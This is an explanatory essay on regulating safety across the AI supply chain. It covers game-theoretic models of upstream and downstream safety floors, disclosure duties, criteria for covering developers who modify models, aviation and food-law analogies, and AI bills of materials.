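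In the model, an upstream firm builds a general-purpose AI system with safety level *b*₀. A downstream firm adapts it for a particular market and raises the level to *b*₁. Customers pay *r* × *b*₁, so a safer product earns more, and the two firms share the revenue. The upstream firm's safety work costs *c*₀ × *b*₀² and the downstream firm's costs *c*₁ × (*b*₁ − *b*₀)², so each further unit of safety costs a firm more than the one before. Either firm can walk away, and then neither earns anything.

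Suppose that *r* is 4, that *c*₀ and *c*₁ are both 1, and that the firms always split the revenue equally. Their profits are

upstream: 2*b*₁ − *b*₀²

downstream: 2*b*₁ − (*b*₁ − *b*₀)².

The downstream firm moves last. Each unit of safety earns it 2. If it adds *x* units, the next bit of safety costs it 2*x* per unit, so it stops at *x* = 1. It therefore adds one unit to whatever it receives. The upstream firm anticipates this, so it expects a profit of 2(*b*₀ + 1) − *b*₀² from supplying *b*₀ units, which is highest at *b*₀ = 1. With no rule, the final safety level is 2 and each firm earns 4 − 1 = 3.

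Suppose a law requires the downstream firm to reach a safety level of at least 1.8, which is below the 2 the firms had already reached. The upstream firm can now invest nothing and leave all the work to its customer. Going from 0 to 1.8 costs the downstream firm 3.24, and its share of the revenue is 3.6. It makes only 0.36, but that is better than dropping out. The upstream firm collects 3.6 at no cost, more than the 3 it earned before. Safety falls from 2 to 1.8, even though the downstream firm has nearly doubled its effort.

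With these numbers, any downstream floor between 1.5 and 2 reduces safety. The worst choice is a floor just above 1.5, which reduces it by about a quarter. If the floor is below 1.5, the upstream firm would earn less than 3 by doing nothing, so it carries on as before.

A strong floor downstream need not backfire, because a law that requires a safety level of at least 2 can't leave a product on the market below that level. But it can be very hard on the downstream firm. If the floor is 2.4, the upstream firm invests about 0.21, just enough to keep the downstream firm from withdrawing, and takes all the profit. Any unexpected cost would push the downstream firm into a loss. If the floor is above 8, no division of the work would be profitable for both firms, and the product would disappear.

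Setting floors for both firms works better. If the law requires the upstream firm to reach 1.2 and the downstream firm to reach 2.4, both do exactly that. Safety rises to 2.4, and each firm earns 4.8 − 1.44 = 3.36.

| Floor set by law | Upstream safety level | Final safety level | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 downstream | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
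| 2.4 downstream | 0.21 | 2.4 | 4.76 | 0 |
| 1.2 upstream | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
| 1.2 upstream, 2.4 downstream | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

A legal restriction can make both firms richer because, without it, both stop investing in safety too early. Each unit of safety brings in 4, but the firm that pays for it keeps only 2. A promise wouldn't solve this. If the firms agreed on safety levels of 1.2 and 2.4 without a law, the downstream firm would do better by stopping at 2.2, where it earns 3.4 instead of 3.36. The upstream firm would foresee this and go back to 1. Laufer and colleagues call the law a commitment device because it makes the promise believable. They suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

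Safety can fall even when both firms face a floor, if the upstream floor is too low. With an upstream floor of 0.5 and a downstream floor of 1.8, the upstream firm would do the minimum and earn 3.35, and safety would still fall to 1.8. A floor on the upstream firm alone never backfires in this model. The frontier laws roughly follow that arrangement, although Laufer cautions that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

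### What the result depends on

The drop to zero investment is an extreme result of an example with one supplier and one customer. A lab such as OpenAI also sells directly to the public and has its own reputation and legal duties, so it is unlikely to abandon safety work just because one group of customers must meet a standard. It might still drop a test that matters only to that group, such as a check on medical advice.

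The result also depends on customers being willing to pay for safety. In Laufer and colleagues' revised model, the firms choose both how safe the product is and how well it performs. A weak safety minimum for the downstream firm can backfire only if the firms would have invested in safety without it. If buyers care only about performance, the firms make no voluntary safety effort for the rule to reduce. The argument therefore applies better to medical chatbots than to coding models that criminals might misuse.

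Laufer and colleagues also assume that the two firms' safety efforts add up to a single total, which the downstream firm can only increase. Fine-tuning often reduces safety, as it did for the medical model in the *SafeTune* experiment. They acknowledge this possibility in a note but leave it out of their model. A downstream rule that caught such losses would have a benefit that their calculation omits.

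For a floor to backfire, the upstream firm must also receive a share of the revenue, and the range of floors that backfire is narrower when that share is small. A rule on a startup would hardly change the behaviour of a developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing from the startup's product. Floors can still backfire if the firms renegotiate their shares after the law is announced. Laufer and colleagues simulated nearly 50,000 games with different floors and shares, and found floors that backfired under all three bargaining methods they tried.

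*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a rival model in which weak rules on downstream companies never backfire. One provider supplies a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Accidents, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost the agencies money, and more safety training makes accidents rarer. Each agency negotiates its own fee with the provider. A minimum level of safety investment for the agencies has no effect if they already meet it. A higher minimum makes them invest more and never makes the provider invest less.

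Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler cost function in the earlier model and to its treatment of competition and bargaining. The cost function explains much of the difference. In Tsoy's model, each further piece of safety training costs an agency the same amount, so the agencies top up whatever they receive until they reach a fixed target. The provider can rely on this even without a law. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the downstream firm adds one unit to whatever it receives, and it makes up a shortfall only if a legal minimum requires it to.

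Neither paper tests its model on real companies, so it is unclear how often a duty would backfire. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. In both models, a safety floor on the upstream provider doesn't make the final product less safe, as long as the floor isn't strict enough to drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy adds that a floor may be desirable because the provider may otherwise do too little safety work. That work benefits all its customers, but their fees don't fully pay for the benefit.

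*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Steven Shavell's 1987 analysis of accident law to AI. When several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule under which one of them loses nothing if the harm occurs encourages that party to do too little to prevent it. By the same reasoning, a frontier law that exempts every downstream company may encourage those companies to be careless.

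### When disclosure acts like a floor

A company can comply with a disclosure duty by publishing a terrible test result, so the duty does not set a minimum level of safety. It could still change both companies' safety efforts by helping customers judge the safety of what they are buying.

In the worked example, disclosure would change *r*, the amount customers pay for each unit of safety. Suppose customers find safety hard to judge, so *r* is only 2. The upstream firm then chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the downstream firm raises it to 1. If published test results raise *r* to 4, the levels become 1 and 2. Both firms do more, and the upstream firm can't rely on the downstream firm to make up for a lower safety level, because no law requires it to. A pure disclosure duty on downstream companies is therefore less likely to backfire than a weak safety standard.

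Disclosure starts to act like a minimum safety standard when buyers or courts expect a minimum score. A hospital might refuse to buy any chatbot that rejects fewer than 90% of harmful requests, or a court might treat a low score as evidence of negligence. If only the startup has to meet the minimum, its supplier could again leave the safety work to the startup. Publishing scores for both the original and the modified model would at least show customers which company had done that work.

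California's SB 53 sets a minimum standard in another way, by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they write for themselves. That standard may be low, but it applies to the upstream firm, and neither model predicts that a minimum standard there would backfire. Use-based laws that set a minimum standard only for the company selling the finished product are closer to the case where backfiring is a risk.

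### Three ways to deal with modified models

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, treat the same problem as a choice for legislators in Britain and the EU. They assume that the makers of the most capable models will already have duties, and consider three options for regulating companies that modify those models. A government could combine them.

A government could regulate downstream developers directly. Officials could then act against a dangerous modification, and well-meaning developers would know what the law required of them. But there are thousands of downstream developers, and compliance would cost the many small ones proportionately more. Downstream developers may also be unable to find or fix a problem in a model they can access only through its maker's online service.

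Alternatively, a government could make upstream developers reduce the risks of modification. It could require them to test how fine-tuning changes the model, check who their customers are, watch for fine-tuning on dangerous data, or leave a safety margin for likely changes. Many upstream developers say they already do some of this. The rules would cover few companies, but many of the measures are impractical once a developer has published the weights. An upstream developer might also ban harmless modifications to protect itself, or store conversations for longer than its customers would like.

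The lightest option is to rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, under which people can sue those who carelessly harm them. Tort law can deal with dangers that no legislator foresaw, and it imposes costs only after real harm. But the victim has to prove that a particular developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury, which is difficult when two companies shaped the model and neither has published much about it. The companies can also agree by contract that one will cover the other's damages. Official guidance could help a little by influencing what courts regard as reasonable care.

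Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and including modification risks in any rules for upstream developers. They would add duties for a few downstream developers if serious harm continued. This is compatible with Laufer and colleagues' result, because any downstream duties would add to upstream ones.

### Choosing which downstream developers to cover

Williams and colleagues say a good criterion should track risk, be easy to measure and hard to game, and not cover too many developers. None of the many candidates they assess does well on all of these.

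| Criterion | In its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the developer | Easy to measure; selects those with the most resources | Poor guide to risk |
| Computing power used for the modification | Fairly easy to measure | Misses cheap changes that remove safeguards |
| Type of training data | Can single out dangerous subjects | Hard to separate weapons data from ordinary biology |
| Changes to safety features | Fairly good guide to some risks | Doesn't show how large the change was |
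| Gain in capability | Probably a good guide to some risks | Needs a test after the modification |

A developer's size is a poor guide to danger, which depends on what the original model could do and what the developer changed. A bank with 50,000 employees adds almost no danger by fine-tuning a model to sort invoices, while one person can remove the refusals from a powerful open-weight model. This counts equally against automatically exempting small companies and against treating them as suspect. The EU's one-third rule has the weakness the table lists for computing power.

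Williams and colleagues suggest that a downstream developer should have duties only if the original model was already regulated and the developer knowingly weakened its safeguards in a significant way, or had some other reason to think its changes created an unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a warning from the upstream developer and a large gain in the model's ability at dangerous tasks. The downstream developer would then have to register with the authorities and show either that the risk had not risen too far or that it had dealt with the risk.

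These criteria would rightly exclude nearly all ordinary startups, but they depend heavily on what a developer knows. A startup that accidentally weakened its chatbot's refusals and ran no test would not have *knowingly* weakened anything, and might have no reason to suspect a problem. It would also have a reason not to check, the same problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan see in triggers based on dangerous properties. Requiring a before-and-after test would remove that reason.

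Requiring the original model to be regulated already also leaves a gap in America. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 falls below the state laws' threshold, so someone who removed its safeguards would have no duties under this approach, however capable the model was. Williams and colleagues accept this kind of limit deliberately because they want downstream duties to reinforce existing rules rather than extend them to new models.

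### How regulators treat a modified aircraft

Aviation already has a system for modified products. An aircraft needs a type certificate, which confirms that its design meets safety rules, and a company that wants to alter a certified design must get a supplemental type certificate. Williams and colleagues give the example of a firm that adds winglets, small upturned wing tips, to save fuel. The firm must show how the winglets affect the whole aircraft, because a part that is safe on its own may make the aircraft harder to control.

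Minor alterations, which don't noticeably affect things like weight or structural strength, need much less scrutiny than larger changes, and a fundamental redesign may need a new certificate. Similarly, European and British regulators let a manufacturer make small changes to an approved medicine by notifying them, but require approval before a change that could affect safety. In both industries, the scrutiny depends mainly on how the change affects the product, not on the size of the company.

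The aviation approach supports testing a modified AI model as a whole and comparing it with the original. Adopting that comparison for AI would be much easier than adopting certification, because aviation regulators begin with a certified aircraft, whereas no American agency has approved the original AI model or decided which of its properties a modifier must preserve. Aviation regulators also deal with far fewer products than the tens of thousands of modified models on Hugging Face.

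### Passing information along the chain

A small developer can test its own model, but it can't disclose facts that its supplier never gave it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examined companies that sell AI to governments and found that those building on other companies' models often couldn't tell an agency what data the original developer had used or how it had licensed that data, even when asked.

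In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank and considered a hiring tool that uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. Under the EU's AI Act, the tool's provider must show that the tool meets the rules for high-risk systems. Yet the Act entitles the provider to only fairly general information about the language model and leaves much of the rest to written agreements. A bank may be able to negotiate for more information, but a startup with one small contract probably can't.

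Developers of open-weight models, however, are often exempt from the Act's duty to inform downstream companies. A startup can examine and test the downloaded weights, but it can't reliably determine from them what was in the training data or which tests the original developer ran.

One possible solution is an AI bill of materials, a standard, software-readable list of what went into a model, such as the base model, datasets and licences, and of the model's known limitations. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to make these lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The required fields were always complete, but they cover little more than the list's format and the model's identity. Fields for limitations, safety risks and responsible use were often weak or empty. A standard form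 is therefore of little use unless the original developer supplies the facts.

*Model Maps* (2026) proposes that mandatory disclosure include a model's ancestry, meaning the models and data its developer relied on. California already requires some disclosure about training data, but a developer can state that it used synthetic data without naming the model that generated the data. Developers may object that such details are trade secrets. A regulator could let them keep the exact recipe secret and still require the name and version of the base model and the results of safety tests, which reveal much less.

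European food law offers a simple way to divide the work of tracing products among businesses. Williams and colleagues describe its rule of "one step back – one step forward", under which each business records where it got a product and whom it supplied. A restaurant doesn't have to trace a contaminated ingredient back to the farm, because investigators can follow the records from one company to the next.

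In a similar system for AI, the upstream developer could publish a record for each version of its model, with its test results, known weaknesses and any modifications it has found risky. A startup would link to that record, describe its own changes and add its own test results. If the startup later discovered a serious fault in the original model, it would report the fault to the upstream developer, which would warn its other customers. An open-weight developer may not know who downloaded its model, but a hosting site could send the warning to everyone who has listed that model as their base model.

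This arrangement would make disclosure easy for the startup, but only if the upstream developer supplied its share of the information. SB 53's transparency reports could provide some of it for the largest models, but a company building on Kimi K2.5 would find no such report. A downstream rule should therefore let a small developer write "not supplied by the original developer" without penalty. A hospital that saw this answer from four startups using the same model would know to ask the original developer.
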